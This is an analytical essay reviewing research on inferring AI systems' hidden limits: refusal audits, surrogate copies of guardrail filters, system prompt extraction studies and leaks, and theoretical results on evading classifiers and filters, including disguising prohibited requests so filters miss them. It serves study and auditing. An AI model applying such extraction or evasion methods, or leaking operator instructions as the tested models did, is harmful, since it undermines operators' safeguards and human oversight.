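Separating the filter from the model was less of a problem here because an open model has no filter unless someone adds one, so the refusals probably came from the weights. But Rager and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish refusals the developers intended from those the model learned by accident.

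### Exposing limits that nobody disclosed

The method proved more useful on models with undisclosed training data. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, retrained for reasoning. Rager and colleagues found that it refused to discuss subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the pandemic. Llama answered questions on these subjects, so the refusals very likely come from the retraining. Asking the DeepSeek model for its forbidden topics had not revealed these subjects, although this had worked well on Tulu.

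The American company Perplexity released a version of the DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity tested the model with a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. Rager and colleagues examined two versions of the retrained model. The full version refused none of the political topics, but a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run, refused ten groups of them. Perplexity's public service behaved like the quantized version, and a company engineer confirmed that the service was using it. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

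This is some of the strongest evidence that outsiders can learn about the limits of a live product, because someone with inside knowledge confirmed what they had inferred. The developer, Perplexity, apparently didn't know about the constraint. It had evaluated one version and deployed another, and testing the first with a fixed list of questions could not have revealed what the second refused.

Limits can also change after an audit. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests language models for refusals, using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. The tests showed differences between models and changes over time. Companies often don't disclose their policies, so outsiders often need repeated tests to detect such changes.

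Counting refusals still misses some censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* examines how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia answer questions about political figures. It distinguishes hard censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves out or plays down something important. Soft censorship is harder for users to notice, as with the milder prompts in DALL·E 3. It is also harder to measure, because an auditor has to decide what a complete answer should include, and people disagree about that on political subjects.

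Auditors don't always need to know whether a filter or the model itself caused a refusal. For example, the cause doesn't matter if they only want to know whether people can get information about a protest from a popular chatbot. It matters when they want to say who is responsible, since one company may have trained the model and another may have added the filter. The cause is easier to identify with an open model such as DeepSeek's, because an auditor can run it without any filters a hosting company might use.

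Attackers can use the same measurements, though how much they benefit is a separate question. The benefit to auditors is already clear. Perplexity's users were getting censored answers from a model the company had advertised as uncensored, and this might have continued if nobody outside the company had checked.

### A copy of the filter

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Hongwei Yao and colleagues trained surrogate models to reproduce the behavior of the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, for under $85 in query fees. They report a rule-matching rate above 0.92. This rate measures how closely the surrogate's answers match the target's on a multiple-choice test of values covering nine philosophical and ethical themes, not how often the surrogate and the filter make the same decision on a request.

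Two systems can agree on ethical questions and still block different requests. The shop's chatbot and a competitor's might both consider honesty more important than profit, but nobody could infer either shop's refund limit from that. The surrogate was also built from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It may have agreed with ChatGPT on many of the questions before the experiment began, so the figure would be more informative alongside the score of an unmodified Llama.

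The researchers also compared how harmful the surrogate's and the target's replies were. The table gives Llama Guard scores for replies to two collections of attacks, and a lower score means less harmful replies. Jailbreaks are meant to get a model to ignore its limits, and injections are meant to insert unauthorized instructions.

| System | Jailbreaks, target | Jailbreaks, surrogate | Injections, target | Injections, surrogate |
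|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the surrogate's score was eight times ChatGPT's, though still lower than the scores of surrogates built with two older methods, the best of which was 0.254. On injections, the surrogates came much closer to their targets. But when GPT-4o did the scoring instead, all three surrogates looked slightly safer than their targets on injections. ChatGPT's surrogate, for example, scored 0.470, while ChatGPT scored 0.528. Yao and colleagues treat a lower score as better throughout, which makes sense for someone who wants a safe model, but a surrogate that is stricter than its target is not a more faithful copy. Similar averages also don't show that a surrogate and its target refused the same requests.

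Another test measured how well the surrogates distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones. On jailbreaks, ChatGPT's surrogate had 94% precision and 85% recall, so it missed 15% of the malicious prompts. DeepSeek's surrogate missed 26.5%. These figures appear to treat the collections' labels as the correct answers, so they would measure task accuracy rather than fidelity.

The experiment also didn't separate the filter from the model. In the version that worked best, the surrogate learned from the chatbot's grades of its replies for safety and quality. Those grades reflect the chatbot's own training at least as much as any filter around it, so the surrogates seem to copy how the chatbots generally respond to harmful requests. That may be useful to a competitor who wants a cautious model cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence that someone can extract a particular company's filter for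 $85.

### Agreement near the boundary

The data on DALL·E 3 show how much a surrogate's fidelity can depend on the test prompts. If OpenAI's public filter were used as a surrogate for the one inside DALL·E 3, the two would agree on 95% of the prompts that the public filter flagged. But DALL·E 3 also rejected 1,308 prompts that the public filter allowed, so agreement over all 3,402 prompts was only 61%. A researcher who had tested only flagrantly harmful prompts might have concluded that the two filters were almost the same.

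Harmless prompts can be just as misleading. The *Door-in-the-Face* study also used XSTest, an older set of 250 harmless prompts, and found that the provider's filter blocked only 1.2% of them. Even a surrogate that allowed everything would therefore match the filter's decisions on nearly 99% of the prompts.

Yao and colleagues tried to learn about the difficult cases. Their method generates new training prompts from the ones on which surrogate and target disagree most, which should produce more prompts near the boundary. But they tested the surrogate on 400 prompts from the jailbreak collection and 800 from the injection collection, and both collections consist largely of prompts that people wrote or gathered as examples of attacks. When they trained ChatGPT's surrogate on one collection and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from about 90% to between 83% and 86%. This modest loss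 suggests that the surrogate had learned something general about attacks, but it doesn't show where ChatGPT's boundary lies between two similar requests.

Outsiders could not thoroughly check a surrogate filter against the ones used by OpenAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, because each comparison takes another query and the answer mixes the filter's decision with the model's. A claim to have copied one of the open filters that Yang and colleagues used would be much easier to test, because anyone can run those filters alone on as many borderline cases as they like.

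## What queries reveal about confidential system prompts

A filter that only allows or blocks gives an outsider at most one bit per query. A system prompt is much easier to extract, because the model receives it as text at the start of every conversation and can repeat all of it in a single reply. The weights aren't exposed in this way, because they are never part of the model's input.

Even for a short secret, the number of queries an outsider needs depends heavily on how much each reply reveals. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues planted a random code of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt of each model they tested. With 62 possibilities for each character, there are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible codes, which comes to 95.3 bits. An outsider who received only yes-or-no answers would need at least 96 of them. If the model would only confirm or reject complete guesses, the problem would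 be the same as Angluin's hidden string, and the worst case would be about 5 × 10²⁸ queries. But a single reply can reveal the whole code. In about nine out of ten of the conversations that produced the code, the tester had sent only one message.

The gap is wider for real prompts, which are longer. English text carries about one bit per character, by a common rough estimate. Determining a 30,000-character prompt would therefore take about 30,000 yes-or-no answers, whereas a model can print it within minutes.

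### What counts as recovering a prompt

Suppose the online shop's system prompt has 40 sentences, one of which limits refunds to $100. The most valuable result for an outsider is to recover the prompt verbatim, because the text includes rules that no customer has ever triggered and that no reasonable number of test messages would reveal.

Often the outsider gets a description of the system prompt instead of its exact wording. The description might be that the chatbot "handles refunds within company limits", which is roughly right but omits the refund limit itself. A rival who wants an equally polite chatbot may not need that number, but a customer who wants a large refund does.

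Outsiders can also infer a prompt from ordinary answers, without getting the model to discuss its instructions. Someone who reads enough conversations with a shop's chatbot will notice that no refund exceeds $100, but can't tell whether the operator wrote that limit into the prompt or the model learned it in training.

Confirming a guess about a prompt takes far less information than reconstructing the prompt, because the question has a yes-or-no answer. Yang and colleagues could similarly recognize a filter that they already had a copy of. If the shop suspects that a rival has copied its prompt, it can run the same model with that prompt and compare the answers with the rival's. But two prompts with the same meaning should produce similar answers, so the shop might be able to show that the rival uses the same rules without being able to show that it copied the wording.

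### Tests in which the researchers knew the prompt

In an early systematic study, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested 11 models with prompts from three collections. Because they knew each prompt, they could count how often they recovered it exactly and how often at least approximately. With one version of Vicuna, an open model, they recovered 42.5% of the prompts exactly and 94.2% at least approximately. Across seven of the smaller open models, the exact rate ranged from 43% to 74% and the approximate rate from 68% to 95%.

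The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of model. The rate of exact extraction from the smallest Llama 2 chat model was 84% on one collection of prompts and 14% on another. The study also estimated the probability that a given extraction had succeeded, which would help an outsider who doesn't have the true text to compare against.

The audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues covers far more models, and much newer ones. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to get each model to output the code, and only an exact copy counted as a success. Of the 363 models in the catalog, 17 could not be tested, for example because they had been withdrawn or produced only audio. The agent succeeded with 296 of the remaining 346, or 86%.

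The other 50 models, including the newest Claude, GPT and Grok models in the October 6, 2026 catalog, didn't reveal the code. The last phase of the agent's campaign took about 2,700 conversations and produced one more success. Developers seem to be getting better at preventing these leaks, but progress isn't steady, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code even though their predecessor GPT-5 didn't.

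Zoppi Serpa and colleagues are careful about what their result doesn't show:

- A model that gave up a meaningless code might protect a password or a patient's record better.
- One success shows that the model put a user's request above the operator's instruction at least once, not that it would do so regularly.
- A success with one model implies nothing about another, even from the same company.
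- It also doesn't show that the model would help with anything harmful.
- A model that kept the code withstood these particular attempts, and others might work.

They also don't offer 296 out of 363 as an estimate for deployed models in general, because the catalog isn't a random sample of them. The figure is limited as evidence about hidden constraints too, because a model that copies a 16-character code correctly might still shorten or garble a policy that runs to several pages.

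### Results from commercial systems

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, reporting "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" from all 41 commercial models tested. An automated agent made up to 20 attempts per model. It needed only a single exchange for 33 of the models and longer conversations for the other eight.

For most of these models, nobody outside the company knew the true prompt, so the researchers needed another standard of success. They converted each extracted text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured how well the texts agreed, both when the agent repeated one approach and when it used different approaches, and took the average:

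consistency = (agreement within an approach + agreement between approaches) / 2.

A score of at least 0.7 counted as success. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex, for example, scored (0.846 + 0.809) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

By the paper's own classification, most of the 41 extractions are weak. It classes 2% as verbatim, 29% as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% as weak, which works out at 1, 12 and 28 models. The weak ones contain little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which anyone familiar with chatbots could write without access to the model.

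Ordinary people and small companies build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and sometimes files, and OpenAI offers them in an online store. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to leaking their instructions. The body of the paper gives the figure as 92.9%.

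The counts for the nine categories add up to 4,318 leaks among 4,648 apps, so the researchers seem to have tested less than a third of the 14,904. They took only 200 apps from each of two categories, which apparently contain most of the untested apps. This probably makes little difference to the leak rate, because the sample is still large and the rate was between 89% and 95% in every category. An earlier study they cite retrieved the instructions of more than 7,000 custom GPTs and put the vulnerable share at nearly 90%.

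How they recognized a leak is a bigger concern. They scored each reply as vulnerable or not, and the paper describes no comparison with the instructions the creators had written, so an app that made up plausible instructions could have counted as a leak. Some creators may also never have asked for secrecy, in which case an app that shows its instructions hasn't broken any rule.

Eight of OpenAI's standard models passed the same test without leaking. Seven of them, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, are also in the catalog that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used, and all seven leaked the planted code in that study. The two studies accessed the models differently and used different prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but they illustrate that a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model won't leak.

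### Why agreement between attempts isn't enough

A model asked about its instructions can describe a system prompt that doesn't exist, because its training included plenty of text about what such instructions look like. It may even describe nearly the same one every time. Agreement between attempts is therefore good evidence that the model isn't inventing details at random, but hardly any evidence that it isn't inventing the same details each time. That was also a possibility with the list that Bing produced for Kevin Liu.

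Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues studied, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and six of these never named the right one in repeated tests. All 11 had passed the consistency test. A company is unlikely to instruct its model to say that a competitor made it, so the false claims probably didn't come from a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues think the claims came from training on the outputs of other companies' models. That is plausible, but if so, other parts of the extracted texts could also have come from training.

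The same doubt applies to what the texts have in common. Of the texts, which include five from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, 96% mention avoiding harm, 91% mention helpfulness and 89% mention honesty. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the industry has converged on the same principles. But the same pattern would appear if the models were describing their training or a typical prompt rather than their actual prompts.

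Some of the 41 models may have had no confidential prompt to find. Zheng and colleagues reached them through a developers' interface, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts*, which introduces the company's published prompts, states that updates to the prompt in its apps don't apply to that interface. Claude Opus 4.5 nevertheless scored 0.87 for consistency. The text it produced could reflect other instructions that the provider had added, or it could be the model's account of how it usually behaves.

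Zheng and colleagues also checked their method on systems where the true text was available. The table gives the similarity between the extracted and true text, again measured with embeddings.

| System | Source of the true text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Claude Code | Software on users' computers | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by its developer, xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open source code | 0.87 |
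| Codex CLI | Open source code | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast | Test prompts that the researchers supplied | 0.60–0.79 |

This is decent evidence that the method often captures the gist of a prompt that exists. It's weaker evidence about constraints, because two prompts can score as similar in meaning even if their rules differ. "Approve refunds of up to $100" and "approve refunds of up to $500" would probably get very similar embeddings. A score of 0.89 also doesn't mean that the extraction contains 89% of the rules.

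Zheng and colleagues ran a related comparison on four models, all with the same known prompt. It included an earlier method that infers the prompt from a model's outputs. That method scored 0.36 to 0.67, while their own scored 0.73 to 0.81. Each method had only three attempts, which may have hurt a method that relies on indirect evidence more than one that tries to get the text itself.

Zheng and colleagues' strongest argument for the consistency score is that it rose with similarity to the true prompt over the course of a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94. But that correlation comes from cases where there was a prompt to recover. A model with no system prompt would be the most informative control. If its answers also agreed with one another at 0.7 or above, the score couldn't distinguish a recovered prompt from an invented one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures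 agreement, not accuracy, when the true text isn't public.

A better check is to look for a detail that the model couldn't have made up, such as the planted code. Real prompts sometimes contain such details naturally. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a prompt passage about the US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 that June. The passage says that these events came after the model's training data and that the notice is the model's only source of information about them. If a model describes such events correctly without searching the web, the information very likely came from its prompt. But this authenticates only the sentences about those events, not the rest of an extracted text.

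### Published prompts and extracted ones

Anthropic publishes part of the instructions its consumer apps give Claude. For each current model, it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use unpublished versions. The pages are dated. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for instance, has an entry for November 9, 2026 that already lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the company's latest models.

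System prompts can contain rules that an outsider would have trouble finding by experiment. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes an example from the Fable 5.1 prompt in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model should recognize Sonic, decline to draw him, and offer an original character instead. An auditor could send a few thousand test messages and might easily never try a request like this.

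Willison also concluded from Fable 5.1's answers that crucial parts of its prompt remain unpublished. The published prompt for Fable 5 mentioned a tool that lets the model end an abusive conversation, but the one for Fable 5.1 didn't. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to unpublished blocks of text that the app adds to the core prompt.

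The model's explanation fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist, though this isn't proof. The published rules for Fable 5 called for a single warning, whereas Fable 5.1 described several attempts to redirect the conversation first, so it wasn't just repeating an old public prompt.

A far larger text appeared in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, a hacker known as Pliny posted what was supposedly the complete system prompt of Claude Fable 5.2, with its tool definitions, a little over two hours after the model's release. The article gives these sizes:

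| Text | Characters |
|---|---|
| Core prompt that Anthropic published | 31,881 |
| Extracted text, total | 953,659 |
| Rules on behavior, memory and safety | about 196,000 |
| Descriptions of 128 tools | about 330,000 |
| 44 guides to particular tasks | about 428,000 |

The published prompt is only 3.3% as long as the extracted text, but that doesn't mean Anthropic hides 97% of Claude's rules. The article attributes the extracted text to Claude Code, and Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish that product's prompts, so the two texts are for different products. Also, about four fifths of the extracted text consists of manuals for tools and tasks such as editing documents, filing expenses or booking a table by phone. The description of one tool is 37,794 characters long, more than the entire published prompt.

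Without the manuals, the extracted rules are about six times as long as the published prompt. Even that ratio is only a rough guide, because a program that can operate someone's computer needs rules that a chat window doesn't, such as the restrictions on deleting files and moving money that the article mentions. Some of the limits in the manuals would matter to users as much as those in the core rules, so the manuals are still relevant to a study of constraints.

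The article cites no confirmation from Anthropic that the text is genuine. Its length is some evidence that it is, since hundreds of pages of consistent technical descriptions would be hard for a model to invent. Outsiders can also test whether a tool works as described, and they may be able to compare parts of the text with the software on their own computers, as Zheng and colleagues did with an earlier version of Claude Code. These checks are easier for the tool descriptions than for the rules about behavior, which an auditor would most want to verify.

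Any such text also goes out of date quickly. According to the article, the corresponding leak for Fable 5, five months earlier, was about 120,000 characters long, roughly an eighth the length of the new one.

### What a prompt leaves out

Even a complete and genuine prompt contains only what the operator chose to write down. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave their models a prompt of a few sentences about protecting a code. The prompt didn't mention weapons, but many of those models would also have refused to help with one. Tulu 3, the open model that Rager and colleagues studied, needed no system prompt to refuse requests.

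A topic's absence from a prompt is weak evidence that the model will discuss it. Only 20% of the texts that Zheng and colleagues collected mention child sexual abuse material, though commercial models generally refuse to produce it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that varied wording lowered the count. Developers may also see no need to repeat the most serious prohibitions in a prompt because they rely on training and filters to enforce them.

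A rule in a system prompt may show where training fell short. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company dealt with these problems largely by changing its app's system prompt. Someone who read the new passages could reasonably guess that the model was less reliable without them.

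Other rules may be responses to recent events. The section on song lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. A rule like this doesn't reveal what the model would do without it, and the model might have refused most requests for lyrics anyway.

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether the app's system prompt causes a refusal, because Anthropic's developer interface doesn't include that prompt. If a model reproduced lyrics through the developer interface but declined in the app, the difference would probably be due to the prompt, though it could also be due to a filter that only the app uses.

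Limits can also exist outside both the prompt and the weights. The system prompt published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model and that Fable has additional safety measures, but its opening description doesn't explain where those measures apply. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it explained that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. To find the boundaries of those topics, an outsider would still have to send queries on either side of them.

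At least one prompt may describe a constraint that training put into the weights. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which disclosed that the company had limited Claude's effectiveness at developing frontier language models, including the design of the chips that run them. According to 凤凰网, the text extracted from Fable 5.2 contains a related statement that training deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimize certain low-level programs for AI chips, and tells the model to be less confident in such work.

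If the line is genuine, the prompt reveals something about the weights that users would have trouble noticing, since a slightly worse program looks much like an ordinary mistake. But Anthropic had already disclosed a similar limit in June, so a model exposed to that disclosure could have invented the line. Even a genuine line wouldn't show how much worse the model had become, or at which tasks. To find out, someone would have to give the model the programming work and compare its results with those of a model that hadn't had the same training.

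## Whether knowing a constraint makes it easier to evade

The intuitive argument that knowing a chatbot's rules makes them easier to evade has three premises. The first is that knowing a constraint shortens the search for an input that escapes it. The second is that an input that gets past a surrogate also gets past the original, so an attacker can do most of the searching in private. The third is that the constraint doesn't change before the attacker uses what they learned. Each premise holds in some cases and fails in others. Proofs also show that an attacker can sometimes succeed while knowing very little about the constraint.

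A customer who learns that the online shop's chatbot refunds up to $100 can ask for exactly $100 without any trial and error, but that request is within the rule. To get $180, the customer needs a message that gets the chatbot to break the rule, and the rule's text doesn't show which messages will. Someone who had mapped the chatbot's actual decision boundary could find them by comparing it with the rule. For most constraints, an attacker should gain more from a map of the boundary than from the rule's wording.

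The wording matters much more if the rule contains a secret exception. Suppose the chatbot approves any refund for a customer who quotes a 16-character staff code. A customer has almost no chance of guessing the code, but one who recovers it from the system prompt can evade the limit with a single message. Most of the models that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested revealed a planted code of that length.

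### Evasion at near-minimal cost

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, were the first to define the evader's problem mathematically. Their example is a spammer with an ideal message, xᵃ, which makes the best possible sales pitch but which a spam filter blocks. The spammer can change the message until the filter allows it, but each change makes the pitch less effective. A message is a list of n features, such as whether a particular word appears, and the cost of sending message x instead of the ideal one is

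a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|,

where aᵢ is how much the spammer loses by changing feature i. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among messages the filter allows. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and can test any others. Lowd and Meek ask whether the spammer can always find an allowed message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The number of queries must grow only polynomially (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ) with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

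They prove that the spammer can do this for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message if the total is over a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close to the minimum as they like. If the features are yes-or-no facts and every change is equally bad for the spammer, the spammer can get within a factor of two of the minimum.

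With numerical features, the spammer evades the filter by estimating all its weights, so evasion does depend on knowing the whole decision boundary. With yes-or-no features, learning the whole boundary may be infeasible. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer can still get within a factor of two of the best possible evasion with only partial knowledge of the filter.

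Some classifiers are much harder to evade. Lowd and Meek describe one that allows only two messages, and the spammer already has the worse one. Finding the better one takes luck or an exponentially long search, as with Angluin's hidden string. Anyone who knew the rule could send the better message immediately.

Lowd and Meek also tested their yes-or-no method on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of a filter and a list of words that the spammer could add or remove. The table gives the medians.

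| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
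| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

Lowd and Meek used the filters' weights to calculate the minimum number of changes a spammer would need to make, so this is roughly what a spammer with complete knowledge could achieve. Spammers without that knowledge typically had to make 11% to 17% more changes, and never more than 50% more. They also had to send thousands of test messages, where a fully informed spammer would have needed none. Keeping the filter secret therefore forced spammers to do much more testing but had very little effect on the quality of the final message.

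These figures exclude the runs in which the search never got started, 16% on the naive Bayes filter and 28% on the other. Lowd and Meek attribute these failures to their own restrictions on what the spammer could change, and think a real spammer could probably have found another starting point.

### Evasion without a map

A linear boundary is fairly easy to map, so these results don't settle whether an attacker could evade a classifier that is too complicated to map. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, studied classifiers for which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex region. These include every linear classifier and several kinds of system that flag anything too far from normal. Goyal and Rademacher had proved that learning a convex region can take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues proved that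 an attacker needs only polynomially many to find an allowed input with close to the smallest possible total penalty for changes, as long as the penalties for separate changes add up as they do in Lowd and Meek's formula.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2012), a longer version of the paper, they show that if the blocked region is convex and there are D features, the attacker needs at most

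L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D

queries. L depends on how precisely the attacker wants to know the minimal cost, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are 100 features, and the attacker knows the minimal cost only to within a factor of 1,000 at the start but wants to get within 10% of it. Then L is 7 and the bound is 1,407 queries.

If the allowed region is the convex one, the bound grows as the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is 10 billion before constants and logarithmic factors, so a polynomial number of queries can still be far too many in practice.

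Evading a constraint can take far fewer queries than mapping its boundary because the attacker needs only one good input. Someone mapping the boundary has to keep querying until the remaining candidate boundaries agree on almost every input. An evader can stop once a single input is allowed and good enough under every remaining candidate, even if the candidates disagree about nearly everything else.

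The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. Nelson and colleagues also consider straight-line distance, which squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root. If the blocked region is convex, getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum can then take at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features and the same 10% target, that is about 10³⁷ queries instead of 1,407. An attacker who would accept twice the minimal cost still faces a lower bound of about 1.3 million. The classifier could be the same in all these cases, and only the attacker's preferences would differ.

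An attacker with a complete map of the classifier's boundary can search it in private and evade the classifier, provided that the classifier allows some input the attacker would want. The theorem shows that evasion is also possible without such a map. An operator who stops outsiders from reconstructing the boundary may still leave them able to find a gap in it, so proving that a constraint is hard to learn doesn't prove that it is hard to evade.

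### Why language doesn't fit the theorems

The theorems assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of them, and gets the same answer every time. Nelson and colleagues point out that real attackers may get noisy answers and can submit only real objects, such as actual emails. An attacker who worked out an ideal list of feature values would still have to write an email that produced it, which is generally difficult. This is even harder with a chatbot, because a language model computes its own internal numbers from the text and users don't know what they represent.

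The cost formula also fits language poorly. It treats each change as a separate loss, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while replacing half its words with synonyms may hardly affect it. Spammers care about the wording of a message because a potential customer will read it, whereas someone trying to evade a chatbot's limits mostly cares about the reply. The cost then depends on the reply, which the attacker can't see until after sending the message.

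Without this geometry, quick evasion isn't guaranteed, but it is still possible. The theorems leave out much of what people know about language, including which requests mean the same thing. Even for spam filters, Lowd and Meek expected such knowledge to cut the number of queries significantly.

### Filters that compute less than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result that doesn't assume any geometry. They consider a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. The filter's developers can query the model without limit while training the filter, but they can't see inside the model. The filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through and run faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would have little point,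 since people could use the filter's own model instead.

The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a fixed amount of computing that nobody can shorten. The best-known design requires repeatedly squaring a number, and cryptographers believe, without proof, that there is no shortcut. In the proof, the puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary, and the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't.

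An attacker in this setting has to know roughly how much computation the filter does, but not what it looks for. The operator could publish the filter's entire code without making the attack any easier, so keeping the code secret doesn't protect against attacks that exploit this kind of gap.

The theorem shows that there is a model that no filter with fewer computational resources can fully protect, and Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof. This is narrower than the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior may be contrived but argue that the lesson is general, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until someone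 used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. A real model might be bad at solving the puzzles that hide requests from a filter. It might also solve one and refuse the request, because the theorem is about filters and doesn't cover refusals learned in training.

The difference in power between filters and models matters in practice. Quanta Magazine describes an October 2025 experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised prohibited requests so that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode them but their filters couldn't. The disguise was much simpler than a time-lock puzzle. The filters let the requests through, and the models answered them. An operator could use a more capable filter, which would cost more to run, or block everything the filter can't read, which would also block some innocent prompts.

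Ball and colleagues prove that a filter that checks the model's reply instead of the prompt can also fail, even if it has more computing time than the model, but only if harm is hard to recognize in the reply. Where harm is easy to recognize, they agree that an output filter is simple to build. The shop's payment software, for example, can check whether a refund is over $100 no matter how the customer phrased the request. They also prove a similar result for filters that rewrite prompts, as DALL·E 3's system did, but it covers only the kinds of edits that some hidden watermark in the text could survive.

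### Whether an input that fools a surrogate fools the target

If attackers can search on a surrogate, the operator sees none of their failed attempts. This helps the attackers only if what works on the surrogate also works on the target, a property researchers call transfer.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests whether inputs altered until they fool a stand-in classifier also fool language models that classify network traffic. The success rate was 50.1% with a stand-in made of decision trees and 50.5% with logistic regression, a far simpler method, so an attacker apparently doesn't have to know what kind of model the target is. But about half the inputs failed, and classifying traffic is a different task from deciding whether to answer a request in ordinary language.

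Other evidence suggests that transfer depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, attacked classifiers trained on ten datasets, including spam and network intrusion data. They used 1,000 queries to train a linear surrogate for each target, then used the surrogate to help generate 2,000 inputs that the target should accept. Linear targets accepted 91% of these inputs on average, compared with 73% for targets that combined 50 decision trees and 62% for single decision trees.

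The surrogate didn't have to be accurate. On one dataset, it classified only 42% of the original examples correctly, yet the target accepted 99% of the inputs. This fits the results of Nelson and colleagues, because an attacker can use a copy that is wrong about most of the boundary if it is right about one gap.

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* that a safety reward inferred from an aligned model's sampled outputs could be used to attack that model and others. The attack required access to next-word scores and control over how the target generated its text, neither of which ordinary chatbot users have.

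The evidence that surrogate filters help with evasion is weaker. The "transferability" section of *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* measures how well a surrogate trained on one collection of prompts can classify another, which doesn't show whether a prompt that fools the surrogate would also fool ChatGPT.

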